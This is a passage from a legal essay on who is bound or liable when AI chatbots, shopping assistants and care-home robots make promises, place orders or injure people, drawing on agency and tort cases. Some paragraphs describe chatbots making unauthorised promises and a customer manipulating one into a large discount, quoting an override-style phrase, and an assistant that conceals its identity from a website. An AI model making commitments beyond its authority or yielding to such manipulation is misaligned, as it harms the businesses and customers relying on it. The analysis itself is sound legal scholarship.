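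Under section 3.11, withdrawing a representative's actual authority does not by itself end the apparent authority, which lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe the representative is still authorized. A hospital social worker, for example, may have arranged several admissions through the robot, with the fee waived each time. If the manager then changes a setting to withdraw the robot's authority to waive the fee, the social worker still sees the same robot at the same desk. People tend to notice when a clerk has left, but nobody outside the home can see a software update, so the home would have to tell its regular contacts.

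### What the tribunal decided in Moffatt

The Civil Resolution Tribunal did not rely on apparent authority in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about a chatbot's promise. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

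Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for a partial refund within a week of the first booking, and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

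Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot could change the airline's fares. Apparent authority would have made the promise itself binding. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement, so the amount can differ. If the visitor's father would have moved into the care home anyway, the robot's false statement may have cost the family nothing, while a binding waiver would be worth $400.

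The case is also a weak precedent because it was a small claim decided on written evidence, and Air Canada did not provide details of how the chatbot worked or the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

A German court has since examined a similar defence much more fully. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments. When the association asked Aesthetify's chatbot whether the firm's two managing directors were specialists in plastic surgery, the chatbot said yes. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification.

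On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the chatbot's false answers were Aesthetify's own conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its training material contained no such error. But after the association complained, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, which showed that it had enough control. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* identifies this influence over the chatbot as the decisive factor. The care home cannot rewrite the orchestration company's instructions itself, but Aesthetify also had someone else reprogram its chatbot, and the court held it responsible for the contractor as well.

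The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Because the case was about misleading advertising, the court did not decide whether a chatbot's promise can create a contract.

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that a chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company that provided it. A user named Liang asked the general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang challenged the answer, the chatbot offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger. The court found nothing to show that the provider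 had used the chatbot to convey a decision to pay compensation, and held that Liang could not reasonably rely on the offer. Neither side appealed, so the ruling became final in December 2025.

The chatbots' different jobs can reconcile the Chinese and Canadian results. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares, which was its job. The Hangzhou chatbot wrote about universities for anyone who asked, and compensating users was not part of its job. The care home's robot is closer to Air Canada's chatbot if the home has assigned it to answer questions about fees.

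DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision by June 2026. It suggests that the German and Canadian rulings may point towards strict liability in practice for what a chatbot says on its company's website. That overstates *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found that the company had not taken reasonable care. But a company that cannot explain why its chatbot was wrong will struggle to prove it was careful.

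In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement in 2026 on harm caused by AI. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier ones. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that, according to the statement, businesses cannot avoid responsibility for false information simply because a chatbot produced it. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the draft statement, explains that claims for negligent misstatement are likely to depend on whether a company or person assumed responsibility for the information and whether it was reasonable to rely on it.

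### Disclaimers, implausible offers and tricks

The home could try to avoid this with a warning. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) states that, under Australian law, a company's internal limits on authority are generally irrelevant unless it has communicated them to the outsider. A notice on the desk reading "The robot cannot agree prices, please ask at the office" communicates the limit, and a visitor who has read it can hardly believe that the robot may waive a fee.

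General warnings that AI makes mistakes are less convincing. The Hangzhou court gave weight to the provider's prominent notices, but the court in Hamm rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots are unreliable. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted the answers. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that boilerplate disclaimers would defeat the reliance that apparent authority protects. Hinojosa is right about warnings so general that a customer would have to double-check everything. But the argument is much weaker against a short, specific notice that people see before they rely on the robot, because apparent authority protects only reasonable beliefs.

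Some promises are too generous to believe, whatever the notice says. If the robot offered the father free care for life, his daughter should check with a manager. Less extreme offers are harder to judge. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reported that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer for being too good, although the offer was plausible. A company has a poor argument for withdrawing an offer if a customer could have expected the same figure from a salesperson, because it would in effect be claiming a right to review every deal after the customer has accepted.

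Hinojosa also describes a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%. The chatbot produced a coupon code, which the ordering system refused. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the order comments. The business cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

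Haggling is not dishonest, and an hour of it does not by itself defeat a claim. The refused code weakens the claim more, because it gave the customer a clear reason to doubt that the business had agreed. If a customer types "you are now authorised to give discounts", any authority the chatbot then claims comes from the customer's words, not the company's. The court in Hamm left open whether a company answers for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions.

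### Can software have apparent authority at all?

Hinojosa argues that existing doctrine already covers chatbots and that courts need not treat them as legal persons. Businesses choose these systems and can supervise them, while customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. One difficulty, Thomson Geer points out, is that agency law developed on the assumption that the agent is a legal person.

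The objection is probably correct as a reading of the Restatement. Under section 3.05, any "person" may ordinarily receive the power to affect someone else's legal relations, but a robot is legally an instrument. Section 2.03 extends apparent authority to an "agent or other actor", which could be read to include software. But the phrase fits people like Arillotta, who seem to be agents and are not.

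The company may be bound even if the robot had no authority to make the promise, because a court can treat the promise as the company's own, like a price tag. The tribunal in *Moffatt* and the court in *Hamm* both reasoned this way about false information. On this view, the visitor need only show that a reasonable person would have taken the robot's words as a commitment by the home.

This works well for statements of fact, such as what the home's fee policy is, but less well for new promises. Someone at the company decided what the price tag would say, but nobody at the home decided to waive this fee, and the Hangzhou court relied on a similar difference. If every sentence from every robot were the home's own promise, a robot that delivers meals could change a resident's contract. To avoid that result, a court can borrow the test from agency law and ask what job the company appeared to give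 the robot, without having to call the robot an agent.

### Does the home have to waive the $400?

Suppose the home had put the robot at the reception desk under a sign inviting questions about rooms and fees, and the visitor saw the sign before she asked. A one-off discount for moving in quickly is an ordinary sales offer, and $400 is a modest part of the cost of residential care. The ban on discounts is a secret limit like the one in *Kidd*. The home is probably bound by the robot's offer unless the visitor had read a notice about prices.

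If the robot made the same promise in a corridor while carrying a blanket, with only the home's name on its chest, *CSX* suggests that the home is not bound. The visitor could still claim for negligent misrepresentation, but she would have to prove a loss, for example from turning down a home that charged no admission fee.

Even if she proves apparent authority, she is only in the position she would be in if the manager had made the promise. In many common-law systems, a promise to give up money may not be enforceable if the other side gives nothing in return. Here the father moved in by the deadline, which should count as something in return.

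Proving that the robot made the promise may be the harder part. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a visitor who hears a spoken promise has only her memory of it, and the orchestration company may hold the only recording. Purchasing systems that can block a bad order don't help either, because software can make promises before any such system checks them, as Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law*. They also explain that a human agent implicitly guarantees that he has authority, so an outsider can sue him personally if he doesn't. The visitor lacks this fallback because she cannot sue the robot.

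### Why the claim stops at the home

The visitor has no such claim against the orchestration company, although its software produced the promise. She had never heard of the company, so nothing it did could have led her to believe that the robot was acting for it. Estoppel fails for the same reason. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider knows, so it usually binds only the company whose name she can see.

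A small "powered by" label on the robot's back would change little. She would learn from it that another company was involved, but not that this company had any say over the home's fees. The result would be different if the robot had offered her a subscription in the orchestration company's name, since that company would then be the visible brand.

A visitor can claim negligent misrepresentation without knowing who the company is, but only if the company owed the visitor a duty of care. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told National Magazine in an interview about *Moffatt* that the "big unanswered question" is whether an AI company owes such a duty to a consumer with whom it has no contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. An orchestration company that configured the robot for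 a reception desk would find it harder to argue that it could not foresee a false promise about fees.

California's AB 316, a 2025 statute, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The visitor would also need a legal claim against the orchestration company. The home is better placed because its contract with that company may allow it to recover the $400.

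## What happens when the company behind the robot was never disclosed?

Apparent authority doesn't extend beyond the care home to the orchestration company, because the visitor has never heard of that company. Agency law has a separate rule for undisclosed principals. When a legal agent makes an authorised contract for a principal without revealing that the principal exists, the other party can usually sue the principal after finding out, and the principal can usually sue the other party.

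The robot's order for a $2,000 mattress falls under this rule if the orchestration company is the real buyer. Suppose that company owns the furniture in the residents' rooms and rents it to the home along with the robot. The home buys replacements on the company's behalf. The company has told the home to keep each order under $500, but it hasn't told any seller about the limit. When a mattress wears out, the manager asks the robot to replace it. The robot orders a $2,000 pressure-relief model on credit, in the care home's name, and nobody pays the bill.

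In this arrangement the home is the orchestration company's legal agent, and the robot is only the instrument the home uses to place the order.

### Three kinds of principal

American law sorts principals by what the outsider, here a seller, knows when the contract is made. A principal is *disclosed* if the seller knows that the buyer is acting for someone else and knows who that is. A principal is *unidentified* if the seller knows that there is one but not who it is. Older works, such as *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989), call this "partially disclosed". A principal is *undisclosed* if the seller thinks that the buyer is acting for itself.

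Sections 6.01 to 6.03 of the Restatement set out who is a party to the contract in each case, assuming the agent had authority to make it.

| Principal | What the home tells the seller | Is the principal a party? | Is the home a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed (§ 6.01) | "We are buying this for Company X" | Yes | No, unless it agrees to be |
| Unidentified (§ 6.02) | "We are buying this for another company" | Yes | Yes, unless it and the seller agree otherwise |
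| Undisclosed (§ 6.03) | Nothing | Yes, unless the contract excludes it | Yes |

The agent avoids liability only when the seller knows the principal's name and can check whether it pays its debts. Otherwise the seller is relying on the agent's credit, so the agent stays liable. H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a teaching page, cites section 2.06 for the agent's liability, but the correct source is section 6.03. Section 2.06 covers the principal's liability.

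A seller who discovers a hidden principal therefore has two debtors, but can collect the price only once. Under section 6.09, winning a judgment against one does not release the other until that judgment is paid.

An agent's liability is different when its principal is disclosed. Suppose the home orders the mattress "for Company X", which never authorised the purchase and did nothing to suggest that it had. Company X is not bound by the contract, and the home is not a party to it. Section 6.10 protects the seller by treating the home as having guaranteed its authority to act for Company X. The seller can claim what it would have gained from the deal, such as a $600 profit on a mattress it has not yet sent. According to Ham's *Agent Liability to Third Party*, the seller need not prove that it relied on the guarantee. The claim fails if the seller knew that the home had no authority, if the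 home had warned that it was giving no guarantee, or if Company X later approves the purchase.

Lawyers have long found the rule on undisclosed principals strange, because people normally choose whom they contract with. *Implied Terms in Undisclosed Agency* describes the rule as well established, though many regard it as anomalous, and proposes explaining it through terms that the law reads into the contract. Rochvarg quotes Lord Mansfield, who in 1785 already described a hidden principal's right to sue as "long settled".

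### Watteau v Fenwick

The ordinary rule requires actual authority, and the home had none for an order above $500. *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), an English case about a pub, is the best-known decision on whether a secret limit like this one protects a hidden principal. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) quotes the facts from the case report.

A man named Humble ran a beer-house called the Victoria Hotel in Stockton-on-Tees. He transferred the business to a firm of brewers, who kept him on as manager. His name stayed over the door and on the licence. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and were to supply everything else themselves. But over some years he bought cigars, Bovril (a beef extract) and other goods on credit from Watteau, who thought Humble owned the business. When Watteau found out about the brewers, he sued them.

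The brewers had to pay £22 12s 6d for the cigars and the Bovril. Mr Justice Wills reasoned that a principal answers for whatever an agent of that kind usually has authority to do, even if the principal has privately set limits, and pub managers usually buy cigars. He compared the brewers to a sleeping partner, who cannot avoid a firm's debts by pointing to a private agreement with the other partners. If secret limits counted, he thought, they would defeat the claim of anyone who dealt with an agent and only later discovered the principal.

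Critics object that none of the usual grounds for binding a principal was present. Humble had no actual authority, because the brewers had forbidden the purchases, and no apparent authority, because Watteau could not have believed that brewers he did not know about had authorised anything. The brewers had not approved the purchases afterwards either. Watteau had trusted only Humble to pay, so the judgment gave him a second, richer debtor he had not bargained for. In 1984 the English judge Thomas Bingham said he would be "extremely wary" of applying the doctrine, if it existed, and in 1990 the British Columbia Court of Appeal refused to follow it.

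*Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901) makes the decision look even weaker. As Rochvarg recounts, a firm authorised an agent named Roberts to buy wheat at a set price. He bought at a higher price in his own name, and the firm approved the purchase. Then the price of wheat fell and the firm backed out. The House of Lords held that the firm was not liable, because an undisclosed principal cannot ratify a contract. Both agents had exceeded a private limit, but only the brewers had to pay. The best distinction is probably that Humble ran the brewers' ongoing business, while Roberts was authorised to make a particular purchase. Rochvarg thinks that undisclosed principals should be able to ratify, and section 4.03 of the current Restatement allows it.

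DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* describes a meeting in August 1928 where the American drafters of the first Restatement discussed a case similar to that of the pub. A man who secretly owned a grocery had told his manager to run it in the manager's own name and never to buy sugar, but the manager bought sugar on credit. All the advisers thought the owner should pay, but for different reasons. Some said the owner had presented the manager to the world as the proprietor. Warren Seavey, who later took over the drafting, argued more broadly that whoever controls a business and benefits from it should pay for its predictable consequences.

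Seavey's reasoning became a doctrine called "inherent agency power" in the second Restatement, published in 1958. DeMott explains that the doctrine was too broad because it risked making principals liable even to outsiders who had notice that the agent lacked authority.

The third Restatement dropped the doctrine but kept the result in *Watteau*. Section 2.06, as published by the American Law Institute, contains two rules for undisclosed principals:

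- **Unauthorised acts.** The principal is liable if it had notice of what the agent was doing, and that an outsider might act on it, but took no reasonable steps to reveal the facts. The outsider must have been justifiably led to change position for the worse, for example by delivering goods.
- **Secret limits.** The principal cannot rely on instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have assumed if the principal had been disclosed.

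The second rule depends on what a seller would have believed if he had known about the hidden business. In Watteau's case, the court imagines that he had known about the brewers and considers whether he would have expected their manager to be able to buy cigars. Relying on a hypothetical belief is awkward, but it answers the objection that Watteau had no actual belief about the brewers.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

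Rasmusen, an economist, thinks that the courts reached sensible results for confused reasons. He would put the loss from an agent's mistake on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. His model of a purchase through an agent adds up the gains and costs for everyone:

(V_p − V_t) − f(c_p, c_t)·X − c_a − (c_p + c_t)

V_p is what the goods are worth to the principal and V_t is what they cost the seller, so the first bracket is the gain from trade. An agent's mistake costs X and happens with probability f, which falls as the principal (c_p) or the seller (c_t) spends more on care. c_a is the cost of using the agent.

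A principal can guard against an agent's mistakes by choosing the agent, writing its instructions, setting its rewards and checking its work. The seller can do less, but it is present when the deal is made and can notice that an agent is drunk or has agreed to an absurd price. If the principal is undisclosed, the seller does not know that it is dealing with an agent. Rasmusen concludes that the case for making the principal pay is then stronger than usual.

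The argument applies well to the mattress order. Suppose two orders in every 100 are mistakes costing $1,500 each, an average loss of $30 per order. The orchestration company could program its software to block any order over $500, at a cost of perhaps ten cents per order. A telephone call by the seller might cost $5, and the seller would have to call every customer because any of them might have a hidden principal. Both precautions cost less than the average loss, but the company's is far cheaper. The seller's call also might not prevent the mistake, because it would reach the care home.

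Giving sellers an extra debtor still has a drawback, which Rasmusen illustrates with a trader who has no assets. The trader agrees to pay $101 for goods that cost the seller $90. He has a 90% chance of reselling them for $105, but there is a 10% chance of a recession, in which case the goods are worthless and he defaults. On average, the seller receives 0.9 × $101 = $90.90, just enough to make the sale worthwhile.

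If a solvent hidden principal behind the trader must honour the contract, it owes $101 even in a recession. On average it would receive 0.9 × $105 = $94.50 from resale and lose $6.50, so it does not authorise the purchase. The lost trade would have been useful, because the goods were worth $4.50 more on average than they cost to make. The principal could make the trade viable by disclosing its name, since a seller who is sure of being paid might accept $92.

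That solution fails when the principal has a good reason for secrecy. A developer buying up plots for a shopping centre, for example, hides its plans so that the last owner does not demand a fortune. The orchestration company has no such reason to hide from a bedding supplier, so the objection is weak here. Rasmusen relies on decided cases and invented examples and does not measure what precautions cost, but it is hard to see how a seller's precautions could be cheaper than a spending cap in software.

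### When the hidden principal cannot step in

Secrecy can also hurt a seller who would have refused to deal with the principal. English courts have therefore limited the hidden principal's right to enforce the contract.

In *Said v Butt* (1920), Said, a theatre critic, wanted to attend the first night of a play. He had quarrelled with the theatre's management and knew it would not sell him a ticket, so a friend bought one for him without saying who it was for. Butt, the managing director, turned him away at the door. Said sued Butt for causing the theatre to break its contract, so he had to prove that he had a contract with the theatre. The judge held that he did not, because a first night was a special event at which the theatre chose its audience, and the ticket holder's identity therefore mattered.

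Courts have kept this exception narrow. In *Dyster v Randall & Sons* (1926), a man bought land through someone else because he knew the owners would refuse to sell to him. The court let him enforce the contract because nothing in the sale depended on the buyer's identity and nobody had lied about it.

*Siu Yin Kwan v Eastern Insurance* (1994), an appeal from Hong Kong to the Privy Council in London, applied similar reasoning to insurance. A shipping agent had taken out insurance in its own name to cover a ship's crew against accidents at work, although the shipowner employed them. The ship sank in a typhoon and two of the crew died. Their families could not collect compensation from the owner, so they claimed against the insurer. They could do this only if the owner had rights under the policy. The Privy Council held that it did, because the employer's identity made no difference to the insurer's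 risk and nothing in the policy excluded an undisclosed principal.

Lord Lloyd's judgment in that case also lists the general conditions. The agent must have actual authority and must intend to act for the principal. The outsider can use any defence it has against the agent against the principal too. The contract may exclude the principal, expressly or by implication, who then can neither sue nor be sued on it. A seller that writes "we deal only with the customer named on the order" can prevent a hidden buyer from enforcing the contract, but may also lose the right to sue a hidden buyer who could pay.

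Under section 6.11 of the American Restatement, the outsider may cancel the contract if the agent falsely said that it was not acting for a principal and the agent or the principal had notice that the outsider would not have dealt with that principal. Silence alone is not enough under this section.

### Who owes the $2,000?

The seller can sue the care home for the full $2,000. The home ordered the mattress in its own name, and it cannot avoid the contract by revealing that it was buying for someone else.

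The seller can also sue the orchestration company. Under section 2.06, the company cannot rely on its secret $500 limit to argue that the home lacked authority. If the seller had known that the home was buying furniture for the company, it would have expected the home to be able to order ordinary care equipment, such as a pressure-relief mattress at a normal price. It would not have expected the home to be able to order a billiard table, or a $2,000 mattress if the company had appointed the home only to buy cleaning supplies.

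The price could matter too. Rasmusen imagines an agent who offers $700 for a $400 refrigerator to get it delivered slightly faster. A seller who knows the money belongs to someone else should be suspicious. But if the principal is undisclosed, the seller may just think the buyer is in a hurry, so Rasmusen thinks courts should hesitate before releasing the principal.

The company might also be liable under the other rule in section 2.06. Its planning software handled the order, so its records may have shown a $2,000 purchase before the mattress left the warehouse. If an employee saw this and did nothing, the seller would have an easy case. It is less clear whether a log entry that nobody read gives the company notice.

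If the home pays $800 and then becomes insolvent, the seller can claim the other $1,200 from the company. The company could then try to recover its loss from the home for exceeding the cap, because an agent has a duty to stay within its actual authority. The home would answer that the company's own software picked the mattress and could have refused to order it.

**The seller knows that another company is involved.** Suppose the order says "purchased on behalf of our equipment provider". The principal is now unidentified. The home remains a party to the contract unless it and the seller have agreed otherwise. The rule on secret limits covers only undisclosed principals, so the seller now needs apparent authority to hold the company to an order above the cap. The seller could argue that the company gave the home a job that normally includes buying mattresses. This argument will often succeed,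 but the seller must trace its belief that the home had authority to something the company did, and the company can say that the seller should have asked for its name. Partial disclosure can therefore leave a seller slightly worse off than complete secrecy.

**The seller had refused to deal with that company.** Perhaps the orchestration company left earlier bills unpaid, and both it and the home know the seller has closed its account. If the seller asks the robot whether the mattress is for that company and the robot says no, the seller can probably cancel the contract and ask for the mattress back. The courts in *Moffatt* and Hamm treated a chatbot's false statement as the business's own, and by the same reasoning, the robot's lie would count as the home's. The seller could instead keep the contract and sue for the money, which it may prefer once a resident has slept on the mattress for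 a month.

If nobody asked and the robot said nothing false, the seller's position is weaker. An English court would consider whether the buyer's identity mattered to the deal, as it did in *Said*. Identity rarely matters when somebody has already paid for a mattress, but the seller has a stronger case if it sold on credit to a known bad payer.

### If no person is at the front

In the third variation, the robot doesn't give the home's name either. It introduces itself to the seller as "Robin", gives a delivery address in a building that several businesses share, and orders the mattress. Most sellers would insist on payment first, which limits the problem. It can still arise when a payment is reversed, or when the seller loses more than it was paid, for instance if Robin ordered 40 custom-made mattresses and paid only a deposit.

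The rules on agents now give the seller no one to sue. Kleinberger (2011) notes in an agency textbook that software cannot be a legal agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Robin is therefore not a party under section 6.03 and has not guaranteed its authority under section 6.10.

Somebody may still have made a contract. A person who signs a false name is normally bound by the signature, and a company that orders through a robot under an invented name should be bound too. It would be an ordinary buyer using a tool, so the doctrine of undisclosed principals would not be needed. But the seller has to find out which company was using the robot. The home, the orchestration company and the model laboratory all shaped what the robot did, and each can say that one of the others was using it.

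The visible agent normally spares the seller much of this work. Watteau could have sued Humble without knowing that the brewers existed. An agent who faces a judgment for $2,000 also has a strong reason to name the principal and pass on the bill, but a robot has no such reason. The law on undisclosed principals thus protects outsiders partly because the person in front of them is worth suing, and outsiders who deal with a robot lack that protection.

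The rule on secret limits also has a gap. As written, section 2.06 applies to instructions "given an agent", so it does not cover a cap in a robot's software, which is a setting in a tool. If the $500 limit fails, the company behind Robin can argue that it never intended to make the purchase. A court should be slow to accept this, since a setting inside the company's own software is even harder for a seller to discover than an order to a pub manager. Rasmusen's principle also supports holding the company to the purchase, because only the company can test the software. Courts would have to reach that result through ordinary contract law or by extending section 2.06.

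### Proving that there is a hidden principal

Even when the care home appears to be the buyer, the seller has to find out that the orchestration company was the real one. The robot bears the home's name, much as the Victoria Hotel had Humble's name over its door, and the misleading sign is partly why nobody asks who the buyer is.

The home might reveal the arrangement when the bill arrives, or the seller might notice that an earlier payment came from the orchestration company's bank account. If the seller sues the home, it may be able to obtain the rental agreement and order records through the court. If the home becomes insolvent, the person winding up its affairs may find them. Few sellers would pay a lawyer to search for a second debtor over one mattress, so the doctrine is more useful to a supplier with hundreds of unpaid orders.

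The seller must also show that the company was a principal, and most companies behind a robot are not. If the orchestration company only supplies planning software, the home is buying the mattress for itself, and there is no hidden principal under section 6.03. This holds however much the software influenced the choice, and even if Lee would call its developer a shadow principal.

Several facts would help a court distinguish the two arrangements:

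- **Ownership.** If the mattress belongs to the orchestration company on delivery, the home was probably buying it for that company.
- **Money.** A company that has promised to cover the price looks more like a principal than one that charges a monthly software fee.
- **Control over the purchase.** A right to choose the model or cancel the order suggests agency. A right to switch off the software does not suggest much.
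- **The home's intention.** Under *Siu Yin Kwan*, the home must have meant to act for the company when it ordered.

The $500 cap could support either side. It may be an instruction about how to spend the company's money, of the kind a principal gives an agent. It may equally be a safety setting that the supplier applies to every customer in case the software makes a mistake. Arguing that the home exceeded its authority would be risky for the company, because it comes close to admitting that the company had given the home authority.

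The rules therefore work much better against hidden buyers than against hidden suppliers. They could make the orchestration company pay for furniture it owns, but they would not make the model laboratory pay for a mattress just because its model recommended it.

### An assistant that does not identify itself

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon knew the customer but could not easily see the software acting for that customer. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

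Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered a temporary halt to the shopping. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

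The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 August. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Perplexity's servers still took part in every step. The assistant sends them pictures of the user's screen and receives instructions on where to go next, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026).

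The ruling fits the view that a robot is its user's instrument, but it does not establish that view for contracts or injuries. The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. It added that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case below McCarthy's article, notes that a software provider that does enough for its users may at some point become the legally relevant actor. He calls the line where that happens undefined and currently invisible.

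On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity's shopping (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see people's passwords.

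Amazon has a milder problem than the mattress seller who deals with Robin. It has an account holder, a payment card and a contract, so it knows whom to pursue if a customer does not pay. But it has no chance to refuse the software or to take extra care with the software's order. If the care home's robot shopped on a website whose terms banned AI assistants, the home would have broken its agreement with the seller. The orchestration company might have no contract with the website, even if its servers chose every click.

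## Who pays when the robot injures someone and the fault lies behind it?

The mattress seller could pursue a hidden buyer because a contract existed, but a resident whom the robot drops has no contract with most of the companies behind it. Her claims against them depend on tort law, which compensates people for wrongs whether or not they had a contract with the wrongdoer.

Suppose the robot is lifting the resident out of bed when it loses track of her left arm. It stops with her in the air and calls a remote operator. The orchestration company has set it to wait up to 30 seconds for an answer, but the maker has set the arms to relax after 20 seconds without a new command, to keep the motors from overheating. The operator answers after 25 seconds, and by then the resident is on the floor with a broken hip. A care assistant is standing beside the bed, but the home has never shown her the lever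 that lowers a resident by hand. The fall causes $80,000 in losses.

A court that knew all this might put 50% of the responsibility on the maker, 30% on the orchestration company and 20% on the home, but the resident knows only that the robot dropped her.

### Showing that a company was careless

To win a negligence claim, she has to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. Under the general duty in California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains.

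The home is the easiest company to sue in this way. It plainly owes its residents a duty, and the assistant can testify that nobody showed her the lever, so the resident can prove this without seeing any code. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two further claims that American law allows against someone who delegates a task: negligent selection, which means choosing a helper without proper checks, and negligent supervision. The law firm FKKS expects courts to look at similar things when a business uses an AI agent, including how the business tested the system and responded to earlier incidents. For example, if the robot had let two other residents slip that month, the home should have stopped using it for lifting.

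The resident will find it much harder to prove that the companies further back were careless. She cannot criticise the maker's 20-second setting or the orchestration company's 30-second setting until she learns about them. An American court would let her demand documents once she had sued, but she would need experts to interpret them, and their fees could use up much of an $80,000 claim. The model laboratory seems to have done nothing wrong, but she cannot know that when she decides whom to sue.

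FKKS also expects the standard of care to rise as the industry settles on good practice, so conduct that looks reasonable today may later count as negligent. People injured by early robots could therefore lose cases that later victims would win.

Courts sometimes help a claimant who cannot know what happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The Supreme Court of California let him proceed against all of them and left them to explain the injury. It relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule under which a court may infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it.

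The resident is in a similar position to Ybarra's, but everyone he sued had some charge of his body or of the instruments around it. The companies that wrote the robot's software never had charge of her in that sense. The rule also normally requires the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the injury, and the companies behind a robot can each deny that they did.

### The remote operator and his employer

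In a variation of this case, the operator answers in time but mistakes a pillow for the resident's arm and has the robot grip the pillow. He was careless, but he probably does not have $80,000.

The resident could instead rely on his employer's vicarious liability. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, he is a company's employee if the company has the right to control "the manner and means" of his work. The rule also requires that he act within the scope of his job, and answering a request his employer assigned is clearly within it.

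The resident has to prove that an operator was connected, that he was careless, and that the company she is suing employed him. She needs a log that she has never seen to prove that he was connected. A wrong answer is not enough to prove that he was careless, because a careful person might have made the same mistake if the picture was blurred and the software gave him five seconds. In that case, the operator would have done no legal wrong for which his employer could be vicariously liable, and she would have to start again with a negligence claim against whoever designed his screen.

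The third is difficult because companies often use contractors. Gabison and Xian point out that hiring a contractor does not normally make the hirer vicariously liable, and that courts look at both the contract and the actual control to decide whether someone is a contractor. The home is not the operators' employer, because it bought a service and does not tell them how to work. The contractor may in turn argue that its operators are freelancers, but that label is not decisive if the contractor sets their shifts, gives them scripts and makes them retrain after a mistake, as Waymo does with its remote staff.

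The orchestration company could even be the employer if its software picks the operator, limits his time and rates his answers. Section 7.07 does not require the control to come from a human supervisor. But a court might see these controls as ordinary terms of a service contract between businesses.

None of this helps with the original accident, because the operator answered within the time he had, and the software that made the fatal decision cannot be an employee.

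### Duties that the home cannot hand over

Under section 7.06 of the Restatement, a company or other principal that must protect another person, by contract or by law, cannot escape liability by delegating that duty, even to an independent contractor.

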